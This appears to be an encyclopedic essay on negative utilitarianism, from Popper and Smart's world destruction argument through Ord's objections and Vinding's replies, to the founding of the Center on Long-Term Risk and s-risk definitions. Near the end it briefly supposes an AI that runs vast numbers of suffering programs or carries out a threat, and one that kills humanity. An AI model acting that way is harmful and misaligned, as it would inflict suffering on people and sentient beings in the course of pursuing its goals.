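# Negative utilitarianism and its influence on suffering-focused effective altruism and s-risk work

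## Popper's remark, Smart's objection and the academic debate, 1945 to 1999

Negative utilitarianism is the moral view that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering. It goes back to a few remarks the philosopher Karl Popper published in 1945, and most philosophers who discussed it over the next half-century did so to reject it. It still found adherents in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many people in that movement came to prioritize existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Those who put suffering first also considered the distant future, but they worried more about s-risk ("suffering risk"), the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all that has existed on Earth. Some of them now study how artificial intelligence could cause such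 suffering. To judge whether their work depends on negative utilitarianism, we need to know what the theory was and what its critics showed.

### Two criteria of right action

According to classical utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, an act is right if no other available act would produce a greater total of happiness minus suffering. The total weighs happiness and suffering equally and includes everyone affected, for as long as the act's effects last. Negative utilitarianism counts only the suffering, so an act is right if no other available act would produce less of it. Simon Knutsson (2019) states both theories in this form in *The world destruction argument*, though in terms of positive and negative "well-being".

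Suppose one act leads to 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and the only alternative leads to 20 and 9. Classical utilitarianism subtracts suffering from happiness, which gives 90 and 11, so the first act is right. Under negative utilitarianism the second act is right because it leads to less suffering. Happiness still matters to a negative utilitarian as a means, since contented people may suffer less or cause less suffering. Weaker forms of the theory also value happiness for its own sake but give it less weight than suffering.

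Both formulas are criteria of rightness. They define which acts are right but not how people should decide what to do. A person could accept either one and still think it best never to calculate in daily life.

### Popper's notes

Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher best known for his account of science, wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in New Zealand during the Second World War. The book attacks Plato, Hegel and Marx as sources of totalitarian thinking. Popper discusses suffering mostly in two endnotes to the first volume.

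In a note to chapter 5, Popper listed what he took to be the most important principles of a humanitarian ethics. The first is tolerance towards everyone who is not himself intolerant. The second is the recognition "that all moral urgency has its basis in the urgency of suffering". The third is the fight against tyranny, by which he meant protecting the other principles through laws and institutions instead of trusting to the benevolence of people in power. From the second principle Popper drew a formula to replace "Maximize happiness". It called for the least amount of avoidable suffering for all, and he proposed it as one fundamental principle of public policy, "admittedly not the only one".

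Popper gave his reasons in the note to chapter 9. Human suffering makes a direct appeal for help, he wrote, and there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone "who is doing well anyway". He also objected to the measurement assumed in the classical sum P − N, which makes sense only if pleasure and pain lie on one continuous scale, with degrees of pain as negative degrees of pleasure, so that enough of one cancels the other. Popper held that, from the moral point of view, pleasure cannot outweigh pain, especially when the pain is another person's.

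Most people would probably agree that happiness is less urgent, which is compatible with happiness counting for something. The claim that no pleasure can ever outweigh a pain is far more radical. Popper did not argue for it at length, and he conceded that rational argument could not completely decide the matter. He also wanted people to share unavoidable suffering, such as hunger in a famine, as equally as possible. Negative utilitarianism does not require this, since N is the same whether one person suffers ten units or ten people suffer one unit each.

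Popper's main worry was political. As William Gorton explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that governments which set out to make people happy end up imposing their own idea of happiness, and that they excuse present misery by pointing to the bliss of later generations. He considered misery a clearer target because people know it from experience and can agree to fight poverty, unemployment, war and disease without first agreeing on the good life. In a passage reproduced in *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, he left the increase of happiness "in the main, to private initiative". He also saw a parallel with his philosophy of science, in which scientists make progress by eliminating false theories, and thought that ethics becomes clearer when its demands are also framed negatively.

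### Smart's two pages

R. N. Smart of the University of London took the formula out of this context and tested it as a moral theory. His two-page paper in the journal *Mind*, *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), also gave the theory its name.

Smart imagined a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler doesn't use it, everyone now alive will die anyway, and there will certainly be some suffering before they do. Using the weapon would therefore reduce suffering, so the negative utilitarian criterion makes it the ruler's duty to use it. Smart argued that we should regard such an act as wicked, so something is wrong with the criterion. Later writers call this the world destruction argument. Smart admitted that the example was fanciful, though less so than it would once have seemed, because the United States had tested its first hydrogen bomb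 six years earlier.

Smart then applied the reasoning to single killings. If only suffering counts, a painless death benefits the victim, who is spared all future toothache and illness. A natural objection is that murder makes other people suffer, because relatives grieve, a family loses its breadwinner, and a society without a rule against killing falls into chaos. Smart replied that a consistent negative utilitarian would think the grief irrational, since the dead are better off, and that a state could keep order by issuing licences for murder. The killing need not be painless either, because the brief pain of a stab in the back is less than the pain in an ordinary life.

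A classical utilitarian can explain what is wrong in these cases, because the dead lose whatever happiness they would have had. Smart thought that the classical view also accounts for much of what made the negative view attractive, since a tortured person is likely to be less happy. He granted that the negative formula had some merit as a conservative principle for politics because, as Popper had argued, people agree more readily on evils than on goods.

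Popper could still condemn the act under his other two principles, tolerance and resistance to tyranny, since a ruler who blows up the world is presumably intolerant and a tyrant. Smart had two answers. The first was that these principles are not basic in the way minimising suffering is. We oppose even a kindly tyrant because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and no later misery can follow once the weapon has killed everyone. The second was that if the principles are basic, they conflict with the duty to minimise suffering, and anyone who takes that duty seriously should give it priority.

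The first answer has some support in Popper's text, which describes the fight against tyranny as a way of safeguarding the other principles. It fits tolerance less well, because Popper asked for respect for the moral decisions of others, and a ruler who kills everybody for their own good overrides nearly all of those decisions. The second answer assumes what it needs to prove, because Smart added a ranking to three principles that Popper had listed without one.

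According to Knutsson, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius published the argument in 1955, before Smart. Hedenius raised it against his own position, a form of consequentialism (the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong) on which some evils cannot be counterbalanced by goods. He wrote in Swedish, and the English-language debate started from Smart's version.

### Was Popper a negative utilitarian?

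Popper answered in the addenda to the second volume of his book. The first addendum, an essay against relativism from 1962, grew out of long discussions with the philosopher William W. Bartley, according to the reader's guide *Facts, Standards and Truth* (2013). Toby Ord summarises the reply in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), citing the addendum's thirteenth section. Popper supposed that Smart's conclusion would follow if "Minimise suffering" were a criterion of right action, but he had meant it only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy, not for individual conduct. Ord, a firm critic of negative utilitarianism, infers that Popper was not a utilitarian of any kind.

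The original notes mostly support this. In them, Popper presents the formula as a principle of policy and says that it is not the only one. Elsewhere in the notes to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he ridicules the hope for a moral code in which one could look up the answer to a hard decision, because such a code would destroy personal responsibility. He is therefore very unlikely to have meant a two-word formula as a criterion of rightness. But he said that suffering and happiness differ "from the moral point of view", without limiting the claim to governments, so he seems to have held the asymmetry as a general moral claim and only the formula as a guide to policy.

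Restricting the formula to public policy does not, however, answer Smart's objection, because the agent in Smart's example is a ruler. Popper avoids the objection because he had other principles and treated all of them as rules of thumb. His views on ends and means also help, since he allowed a bad means only as the lesser of two evils and thought people had a duty to be sceptical of their own predictions whenever the immediate result of an act is itself evil.

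Smart's brother, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, reached much the same conclusion about Popper in a 1989 chapter, *Negative utilitarianism*, where he wrote that the principle of charity should keep us from reading Popper as a negative utilitarian in his brother's sense. The chapter also discusses a symposium in which H. B. Acton and John Watkins both considered the theory and rejected it. Knutsson counts J. J. C. Smart himself in 1973, Rem B. Edwards, Mario Bunge, David Heyd, and Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist in 1995 among those who endorsed his brother's objection. Hardly anyone defended negative utilitarianism, and attempts to state it more carefully made little progress. The 2002 article *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus* examines several ways of giving pain priority over pleasure and finds none of them satisfactory as a theory of benevolence, although it considers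 two versions that count preferences instead of feelings worth further study.

### Matching cases against the classical view

Knutsson disputes Smart's claim that classical utilitarianism "does better in these matters", which few people had examined for sixty years. He argues that classical utilitarianism can also make it right to kill everyone, in cases at least as bad, so the world destruction argument is no reason to prefer the classical theory. He does not deny that negative utilitarianism can have this implication. He collects five "elimination arguments" from the literature, two against the negative view and three against the classical one. In each, the theory it targets implies that the killing would be right.

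| Argument | Target | The case |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Negative | Someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth. |
| Paradise with Suffering | Negative | The world is a paradise but will contain some suffering, perhaps mild and brief, if it goes on. Someone can kill everyone in it instantly and painlessly. |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | Classical | If humans or other sentient beings survive, the future will hold more suffering than happiness. Someone can kill them all painlessly. |
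| Suboptimal Earth | Classical | Someone can kill everyone and put new beings in their place, such as sentient machines. The total of well-being will be higher, perhaps only slightly. |
| Suboptimal Paradise | Classical | The world is a paradise with no suffering at all. Someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total. |

Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that the replacement cases had already led many philosophers to reject total utilitarianism. Academic writers have barely mentioned these cases since, though they have continued to cite the case against the negative view routinely. J. J. C. Smart thought that a classical utilitarian could become a world exploder only if they shared Schopenhauer's belief that sentient beings are mostly miserable. Suboptimal Earth is a counterexample, because the people who die in it may be very happy, so long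 as their successors are happier.

A classical utilitarian might answer that such killings would be right in fewer situations under classical than under negative utilitarianism, or less objectionable where they are right. Knutsson doubts that anyone can count possible situations in a way that supports the first claim, and he notes that in some cases the killing is right only on the classical view. Suppose the present population's future holds 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, while its replacements' future would hold 500 and 200. Killing and replacing the population would raise happiness minus suffering from 60 to 300, which makes it right on the classical view, but it would also raise suffering fivefold, which makes it wrong on the negative view.

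On the second point, Knutsson appeals to ordinary judgments about killing. We find it least objectionable when it prevents something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder others. Killing to make room for happier beings lacks that justification. Knutsson adds that the world as it stands would be no great loss, and cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from –10 to 10. They gave caged hens –8 and –7, but they gave chickens raised for meat 3 and –8, a disagreement too wide for the figures to be strong evidence. Knutsson also does not believe in positive well-being. Readers who do will think that ending a happy world destroys something of great value, and they may rank the cases differently.

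Another defence is that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice. Under both theories, there are considerations for and against this claim. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer in their place, with nobody left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, creatures that suffer could evolve again. Humans who spread into space might reduce suffering there or increase it. Knutsson thinks that artificial intelligence is among the likelier causes of human extinction, but a system that killed humanity might go on to fill space with sentient beings, which gives negative utilitarians a strong reason not to use it for that purpose. Advocates of either theory also have strong tactical reasons to compromise with people who want the world to continue. Knutsson guesses that the two theories are about equally likely to recommend killing everyone in real life,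 and he puts the burden of proof on those who think otherwise.

Utilitarians sometimes reply instead that a good person would follow firm rules against killing and not calculate the consequences. This reply helps neither side more than the other. It also doesn't change the utilitarian criterion of rightness, by which killing everyone would still be right if it had the best results.

Knutsson's case against the standard use of the argument is strong, because a critic who objects to the *killing* in Smart's example has the same reason to object to classical utilitarianism. Knutsson largely sets aside a different objection about what makes outcomes good, which is that an empty world is not better than a paradise with one pinprick in it. The comparison also doesn't make either theory acceptable, since someone who believes in a moral rule against killing innocent people can take all five cases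 as reasons to reject both.

### Mayerfeld's duty to relieve suffering

The American political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld kept Popper's asymmetry while accepting such a rule in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), a book-length academic defence of the idea that suffering has special moral weight.

Mayerfeld understands suffering as feeling bad overall. This differs from physical pain, since a runner at the end of a good race may hurt without suffering, and a grieving person may suffer without bodily pain. It also differs from frustrated desire, since a desire can go unfulfilled without the person ever finding out. Mayerfeld holds that we can compare, at least roughly, how intensely different people suffer. Without such comparisons, someone with a duty to relieve suffering could not tell whom to help first.

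Mayerfeld then argues that suffering is worse than happiness is good, so the duty to relieve suffering is stronger than the duty to promote happiness. He relies on judgments about cases. He thinks, for example, that the lifelong bliss of any number of people could not justify allowing the lifelong torture of one. Many readers will agree, but this example involves the most extreme suffering. It gives much less support to the idea that mild discomforts take priority over great joys, which strict negative utilitarianism also implies.

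The larger difference from the view Smart attacked is in what the duty permits. Mayerfeld treats it as a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier moral consideration opposes it. Those considerations include constraints on what we may do to other people, even to reduce suffering. On this view, Smart's ruler may not use the weapon, because it is wrong to kill people who have not consented to die, however much pain their deaths would prevent. A view of this kind can still imply that a world without sentient beings would contain less of what matters most, but it rules out killing anyone to bring that world about.

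## Ord's objections and the replies from suffering-focused writers, 2006 to 2020

Seven years after Mayerfeld's book, Brian Tomasik, an American, began to publish essays about suffering on his personal website. He graduated in computer science in 2009 and worked on Microsoft's search engine until 2013. In some of the essays he asks whether insects feel pain or whether video-game characters matter morally, and in one he estimates the density of tiny animals in reservoirs.

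The moral view behind the suffering-focused replies starts from the worst suffering. One of Tomasik's examples is the brazen bull, a hollow metal statue in which ancient rulers reportedly roasted people alive. Tomasik (2013), in *Three types of negative utilitarianism*, gave no settled answer to whether any amount of happiness, enjoyed by any number of people, could outweigh such suffering. He described three intuitions about suffering that cannot all be true. For example, if enough happiness can outweigh a pinprick, and enough pinpricks are together as bad as the bull, then enough happiness can also outweigh the bull, which many people find impossible to believe.

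Someone who denies that happiness can outweigh even a pinprick is a pure negative utilitarian. Someone who denies that pinpricks can add up to the brazen bull holds that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond some threshold. Someone who accepts both claims must grant that a vast amount of happiness could outweigh the bull, but can still give suffering more weight. Tomasik did not know which of these views he held, but thought it hardly mattered because all three have roughly the same practical implications. That is plausible when choosing between relieving torture and entertaining people who are already content, but less so when asking whether a huge, mostly happy population should exist at all. Someone who counts suffering three times as heavily as happiness could welcome such a population even if some of its members were tortured, while someone who accepts the threshold could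 not.

Tomasik later described a "consent-based" negative utilitarianism. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), Magnus Vinding considers it very similar to his own view that no good can outweigh suffering the victim finds unbearable.

### Four forms of the theory

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, wrote his 2013 essay because he was surprised that friends in the movement called themselves negative utilitarians, and he wanted to persuade them that the theory was a "non-starter". He distinguished four forms of it, which differ in how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering.

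| Form | How happiness counts | Happiness needed to outweigh 10 units of suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Not at all, except as a means | No amount is enough |
| Lexical | Only to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering | No amount is enough |
| Lexical threshold | Fully, until suffering passes a certain point | No amount, if the 10 units lie past that point |
| Weak | For less than suffering | A finite amount, such as anything over 30 |

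A simple formula for the weak form is value = happiness − w × suffering. Setting w = 1 gives classical utilitarianism, and a larger w gives suffering more weight. The 30 in the table comes from w = 3.

No finite w can produce the other forms. Even if w is a million, just over a million units of happiness outweigh one unit of suffering, whereas under the lexical form no amount of happiness does. Under the threshold form, no amount of happiness outweighs suffering past the threshold. The absolute form differs from the formula even in a world without suffering, because it ranks 100 units of happiness equally with 1 unit, while the formula ranks 100 units higher for every finite w.

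Ord opened by claiming that, to his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Vinding disputes this in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022), quoting a list that Knutsson compiled. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist counted themselves "members of the negative utilitarian family". John Watkins called himself "sort of negative utilitarian", and Thomas Metzinger proposed a "principle of negative utilitarianism". Clark Wolf argued that social and population choices should aim to minimise suffering and deprivation.

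These examples refute Ord's claim as he framed it, because he counted the weak forms as true negative utilitarianism and Arrhenius and Bykvist held a weak form. This is also why they could endorse Smart's world destruction argument, which they aimed at the strict theory. Ord was much closer to the truth about the absolute form. Wolf gave happiness some value, and several others on the list described their views only as resembling negative utilitarianism. Academic interest has also continued. In *Exit Duty Generator* (2023), Häyry revises the theory by basing value on needs instead of pleasure and pain, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

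### Lost happiness and the pinprick

Ord called absolute negative utilitarianism "devastatingly callous". He imagined a utopia full of love, excitement and joy, with no suffering, whose people are threatened with lives that offer only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. You could prevent this, but the theory gives you no reason to, because nobody would suffer either way.

Lukas Gloor's theory of tranquilism (2017) offers a reason to accept the indifference. Vinding explains it as the view that an experience is bad only insofar as it contains a craving for it to change. A person who is content with their experience as it is is already in the best possible state, and ecstasy would not improve on it. Gloor thinks we overrate pleasure because it usually comes as relief. In ordinary life we are often slightly thirsty, bored or uncomfortable in tight shoes, and intense pleasure makes us stop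 noticing. Visiting a friend we have missed may therefore take us from mild dissatisfaction to none, although it feels like going from neutral to good.

Some psychological evidence supports this. A review by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, which Vinding cites, found that people have many more techniques for escaping bad moods than for bringing on good ones. This is evidence about what motivates people, but it doesn't show that joy has no value when they feel it. A person can enjoy unexpected music without having craved it.

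Knutsson and Vinding, in an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, go further and deny that anything has positive value for its own sake. They replace the scale from negative through neutral to positive with one from flawed to flawless. In their view, excitement and gladness exist but cannot make a life better than flawless, and most lives probably never become flawless. Empty space is also flawless, so there is no reason to fill it. Teo Ajantaival calls such views "minimalist" because they define a better outcome only as one with less of what is bad.

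All these replies have the same drawback. If contentment is as good as ecstasy because neither contains a flaw, then dreamless sleep and never having existed are just as good. Tranquilism is a little easier to accept because Gloor meant it only as an account of the value of experiences. A tranquilist can still care about achievements or life goals, and so may have a reason to save Ord's utopia that an absolute negative utilitarian lacks.

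Ord expected most people to retreat to the lexical form, which prefers the happier world when suffering is equal. He then imagined that one inhabitant of the utopia pricks a thumb on a thorn while smelling a rose and finds the scent well worth the pain. On the lexical view, it would be right to reduce everyone's lives to muzak and potatoes if this prevented the prick.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering critique, Vinding mainly objects that both stories begin inside the utopia and so describe the alternative as a loss. He asks us to start from nothing and choose between creating a blissful world that contains a moment of suffering and a world where everybody is perfectly untroubled. The blissful world is then less obviously better, since only that world has a victim. Vinding also notes that a theory based on preferences could forbid ruining the existing utopia, because its inhabitants want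 to keep it.

Changing the starting point weakens the example, but it does not explain why the person with the sore thumb is wrong to think the rose was worth it. To claim that the person is wrong, Vinding has to treat the painful moment as a separate victim, whose suffering the same person's later enjoyment cannot make up for, and few people think of their own lives in this way.

### From agony to a pinprick

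The threshold form avoids the rose thorn objection because it allows happiness to outweigh small pains. *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that few people believe the absolute version. If that is right, the threshold form has the most followers in effective altruism. Ord argues against this form through a chain of small steps.

1. Start with a million people in extreme agony, and compare them with a million people whose pain is barely less intense. The first situation is worse, but only by some finite factor.
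2. Keep lowering the intensity by barely noticeable amounts until each of the million feels only a pinprick. The agony is still only finitely many times as bad as the pinpricks, because multiplying finitely many finite factors gives a finite number.
3. Now remove people one at a time until a single person with a pinprick is left. The factor remains finite.
4. Some amount of happiness outweighs a single pinprick. Ord suggests a happy year.
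5. Add happiness in small steps until the total is as many times better than that year as the agony is worse than the pinprick. This much happiness outweighs the agony of a million people.

If there were a thousand steps in intensity and each made the pain 5 per cent worse, agony would be about 1.5 × 10²¹ times as bad as a pinprick. But a threshold requires more than a large finite factor, so its defenders have to reject a link in the argument. They could say that a barely noticeable increase in pain makes it infinitely worse, that one additional pinprick does so, or that happiness eventually stops adding enough value.

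Vinding answers in the Center for Reducing Suffering critique that Ord has assumed what he needs to prove. The phrase "finitely many times as bad" makes sense only if real numbers can measure all value and can be added up. Someone who believes in the threshold can say that some suffering is worse than any number of pinpricks without calling it infinitely worse.

This is a fair criticism of Ord's wording, but the chain argument doesn't need the numbers. Suppose that, for each pair of neighbouring pains, enough instances of the milder one are worse than a single instance of the sharper one. Applied at every link, this implies that enough pinpricks are worse than agony. Anyone who denies the conclusion must deny the supposition for some pair, or deny that "worse than" carries over from link to link. In a 2021 paper on many-valued logic, in which a statement can be partly true, Knutsson offered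 a more technical way to avoid the conclusion. The claim that enough of the milder pain is worse could become gradually less true in the middle of the chain, with no single link where it fails. This removes the sharp line but gives up the ordinary rule that every statement is either true or false.

Vinding also argues that a threshold exists because some suffering is so intense that the victim cannot consent to it, however hard they try, and judges that no good could make up for it. On his view, pain that a person can still accept differs in kind from pain that they cannot, even if the two are close in intensity. He concedes that this makes a split second of unbearable suffering worse than any duration of intense but bearable suffering. He thinks the case would hardly arise in reality, because people in severe pain for a long time will almost certainly find it unbearable eventually. The practical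 advice is therefore to prevent both. In theory, though, the implication he concedes is about as hard to accept as Ord's jump.

### A trade that everyone wants

The weak form has no threshold, so the chain argument does not apply to it. Ord's first worry is that this form has no clear meaning. To say that suffering counts three times as much as happiness, we need a unit for both. If a unit is a quantity of moral importance, then one unit of each matters equally by definition, and the theory becomes classical utilitarianism. The only other measure Ord can think of is how much an experience adds to or takes from a person's well-being.

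That measure leads to what Ord considers the main argument against every form of negative utilitarianism. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in exchange for 10 units of happiness. Each person's well-being rises by 5, but with w = 3 the trade scores 10 − 15 = −5, so the theory forbids it even though it benefits everybody. The same problem arises with a smaller w. At w = 1.5 this trade scores +2.5, but trading 5 units of suffering for 6 of happiness scores −1.5. The absolute and lexical forms reject all such trades, and the threshold form rejects those in which the suffering is severe enough.

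In the Center for Reducing Suffering critique, Vinding suggests a third measure, how intense an experience feels. Suffering of a given intensity might lower well-being three times as much as equally intense happiness raises it. If Ord's 5 and 10 are units of intensity, the trade makes each person worse off, and the theory is right to reject it. This reply requires comparing the intensity of a pain with that of a pleasure, which Vinding admits is questionable, though he adds that classical utilitarians need a common scale as well. But once the extra weight is part of well-being, the theory just adds up well-being and weighs gains and losses equally, as classical utilitarianism does. The two then disagree only about how bad suffering is for the person who suffers.

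Many everyday trades of suffering for happiness may also prevent other suffering. Ord mentions people who go to the gym or sprint for a bus to reach the theatre, but Vinding points out that exercise prevents later ill health and that arriving late is embarrassing. This reply covers a good number of cases, but Ord can stipulate that the happiness in his example prevents no suffering.

Vinding also reverses the example by supposing that everyone *refuses* 5 units of suffering in exchange for 10 of happiness. Classical utilitarianism implies that the trade is worth 10 − 5 = +5 and so, in theory, should be imposed on them. The objection then seems to count against any theory that fixes an exchange rate without asking the people concerned. But if the units measure well-being, as Ord intends, the people who refuse are mistaken about their own good, whereas the people in his example are not.

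A more promising reply is to apply the asymmetry only between people. Vinding cites Derek Parfit's "compensation principle", which says that benefits to one person who is already well off cannot make up for burdens on another. Mayerfeld, too, was more confident of the asymmetry between lives than within one. On this view, people may accept pain for their own later joy, but nobody may impose it on them for the joy of others. The view permits Ord's trade but abandons the formula, which adds up suffering regardless of who feels it, so someone who holds the view is no longer a negative utilitarian in the usual sense.

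### Ord's explanation of the intuition

Ord believed that his friends were responding to a real moral concern but had misidentified it. When Popper compared a suffering person with a happy one, he varied two things at once: whether we relieve suffering or add happiness, and whether we help someone badly off or well off. To separate them, Ord asked whether we would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who chooses the second, or even hesitates, is at least partly concerned for the worse off.

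In the Center for Reducing Suffering critique, Vinding objects that we naturally imagine the happiness relieving the wretched person's misery. He instead proposes a choice between preventing extreme suffering for someone otherwise very well off and giving wretched people pleasures that relieve none of their suffering. He suspects most people would prevent the suffering. Neither writer offers survey data for these cases. The two examples also differ in how severe the suffering is, so a person could consistently agree with both by giving priority to the worse off in general and to extreme suffering above all.

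Ord's second explanation for why some people would rather relieve present misery than create new happy lives is that they may doubt that adding people to the world is valuable. This doubt concerns population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. People who have it can still think it good to make existing people happier. Vinding suggests instead that creating happy people seems less urgent because suffering matters more than happiness.

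Ord also called it "perfectly reasonable" for classical utilitarians to concentrate on suffering because doing so is often the more effective way to do good. People who rejected negative utilitarianism could therefore still do much of what his negative utilitarian friends wanted to do.

### Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics*

In his 2020 book, Vinding argues that reducing suffering should take precedence over making untroubled people happier. He offers many separate arguments so that readers can accept this conclusion without accepting all of them. Vinding was once a classical utilitarian and, by his own account, had avoided thinking about how bad suffering can get.

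One of them concerns obligation. Few people would take a hundred dollars if it meant that a stranger would be tortured for an hour. Yet refusing to give up a hundred dollars to prevent an hour of torture seems far less terrible to most of us, even though the two possible outcomes are the same. Vinding attributes the difference to a bias in favour of omissions, while someone who believes in moral rules against harming people will say that it reflects a real distinction.

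Other arguments compare happiness and suffering directly. Gloor and Adriano Mannino imagine a choice between flying to an empty planet to create a million happy beings and flying to another to help a thousand miserable ones. Many people would help the thousand. Vinding asks how much of the worst possible suffering we would endure for ten years of the greatest possible bliss. Some would refuse any amount, and he guesses that the most willing would accept about a day, a ratio of 3,650 days of bliss to one of suffering. If that guess is right, extreme suffering should dominate most practical decisions. But accepting a day still implies an exchange rate, so it supports a weak view with a very high w rather than a threshold.

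Vinding argues for a threshold in a chapter on what he calls the principle of sympathy for intense suffering. His central case is Dax Cowart, a pilot who was severely burned in a gas explosion in 1973, when he was 25. Doctors treated him for 14 months despite his repeated wish to die. Cowart later earned a law degree, married and called his life happy, but he still said that he should have been allowed to die and that no happiness could compensate for what he went through. Under Vinding's principle, we should accept such judgments and give preventing this kind of suffering priority over everything else.

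But people could also judge, at the height of some joy, that the joy outweighed any agony. Vinding doubts that such states exist. If they do, he says, we should side with those who are worst off. That may be the right choice, but it means the priority of suffering is partly an assumption of the principle and doesn't follow only from respecting what people say about their own experiences.

Up to this point in the book, Vinding appeals to what well-informed people would accept on reflection. In the next chapter, he argues from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. He claims that extreme suffering truly has greater moral significance than anything else. Realism has some appeal here, because agony seems bad to the person in it without any outside judgment, whereas only an observer would find fault with a contented state that lacks ecstasy. However,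 the badness of agony alone does not establish its priority, because a realist could accept it and still hold that joy is truly good and can outweigh agony.

The second half of the book is about practice. It first covers our uncertainty about the effects of our actions and the case for cooperating with people who hold other values. Vinding firmly rejects violence, even though he accepts that, on his principle, it would have been better if the world had never existed. He recommends extending moral concern to non-human animals, promoting concern for suffering, reducing s-risks, donating and doing more research. He also discusses David Pearce's proposal to abolish suffering in all sentient life. Finally, he advises readers to look after their own development so that they can keep helping for decades.

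Very little of this requires utilitarianism. Tomasik coined the term "suffering-focused ethics", and Vinding uses it to build a coalition of people who give suffering special priority for different reasons. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) says that most such views are pluralistic, meaning that things other than suffering also matter morally. Knutsson and Vinding count as suffering-focused both moralities built on compassion and other virtues, and views that combine a duty to reduce suffering with rights to life and autonomy, as Mayerfeld's does. They also include the view of the Swedish philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson, who held in 1979 that it is never acceptable to benefit people with acceptable lives when this means someone else's death or unbearable suffering.

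The members of this broad coalition agree on less than its name suggests. Some might focus mainly on people close to them. Knutsson and Vinding say that s-risks become a key priority for people who both care about the scale of suffering wherever it occurs and believe that these risks account for most of the suffering we should expect. The second condition is a factual claim about the future, which no theory of value can establish.

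## From moral view to s-risk research, 2013 to 2020

In 2013 Tomasik and some effective altruists in Switzerland founded the Foundational Research Institute to study factual claims of this sort. Tomasik ran a Facebook poll that July to choose its name, and in October he left his job to focus on research, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. Volunteers did all of the institute's work in its first year. In 2014 it spent $28,422, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page.

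Tomasik explained in *My Donations Past and Present* why he wanted research before activism. He doubted that many of the usual projects reduced suffering at all, and he had changed his mind about where to donate. In 2009 he donated to what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making advanced AI safe. He then began to worry that preventing extinction might increase suffering, and went back to funding vegan advocacy. By 2014 he favoured the institute again, because he thought its work could help people with very different values reach a compromise. He still considered it harmful to promote space colonisation or recovery after a global disaster.

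The institute was part of what became the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss and German charity that also worked on global health and animal welfare. Until about 2016 the institute wanted its researchers to share a suffering-focused outlook, but then dropped this condition for people who were otherwise a good fit. The foundation gradually made s-risks its main concern, and after feedback from other effective altruists it did less public moral advocacy and more research. In 2019 it moved from Berlin to London. In its plans for 2020, the foundation said that people found the institute's name grandiose and confusing, and easily mistook the foundation for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a separate British organisation. In March 2020 the institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR).

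### What counts as an s-risk

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor made the case for the new field in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They objected that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk puts an empty universe in the same category as one full of misery. They defined s-risks separately, as events that would cause vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far.

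The two categories only partly overlap. If humanity died out and left a lifeless universe, that would be an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk. Conversely, Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy beings where some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The event is an s-risk, but humanity has still fulfilled most of its potential, since there are ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one.

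DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, follows Tobias Baumann in sorting s-risks by their cause:

- **Incidental** s-risks are by-products of some other goal. An AI might run vast numbers of programs that can suffer because they do useful work, or simulate evolution in enough detail to reproduce the suffering of animals.
- **Agential** s-risks come from someone who causes suffering on purpose, such as a sadistic ruler with powerful technology, or an AI that carries out a threat.
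- **Natural** s-risks involve suffering that nobody causes, like that of wild animals, and that a future civilisation could relieve but doesn't.

Under the original definition, a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants had an occasional headache counted as an s-risk, because it could contain more suffering than all of Earth's history. Some readers took this to mean that the whole utopia should be prevented. By August 2019 the institute had therefore revised the definition to cover only suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to the future suffering that we should expect and could influence.

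The new wording excludes the headaches but makes what counts as an s-risk depend on our beliefs about other future suffering. If we discovered a much larger source of future suffering, a smaller danger could stop being an s-risk even though nothing about it had changed. The revision also makes it nearly true by definition that s-risks matter to anyone who gives priority to suffering, as long as something can be done about them.

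### Gloor's argument about priorities

In 2018 Gloor wrote about how people should choose where to put their effort, and called a moral view "downside-focused" if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. Whether a view qualifies depends on facts as well as values, so even classical utilitarianism would count for someone who expected a terrible future and saw little chance of creating much happiness.

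As far as we know, all the suffering in the universe takes place on Earth. Gloor imagines a 10 per cent chance that life here goes on as it is now, and another 10 per cent chance that civilisation spreads into space and fills it with suffering. Cutting the second chance by one percentage point would prevent far more suffering than turning every future of the first kind into a paradise, which would remove only one planet's worth. Someone whose main concern is suffering should therefore put preventing the worst futures ahead of bringing about the best ones.

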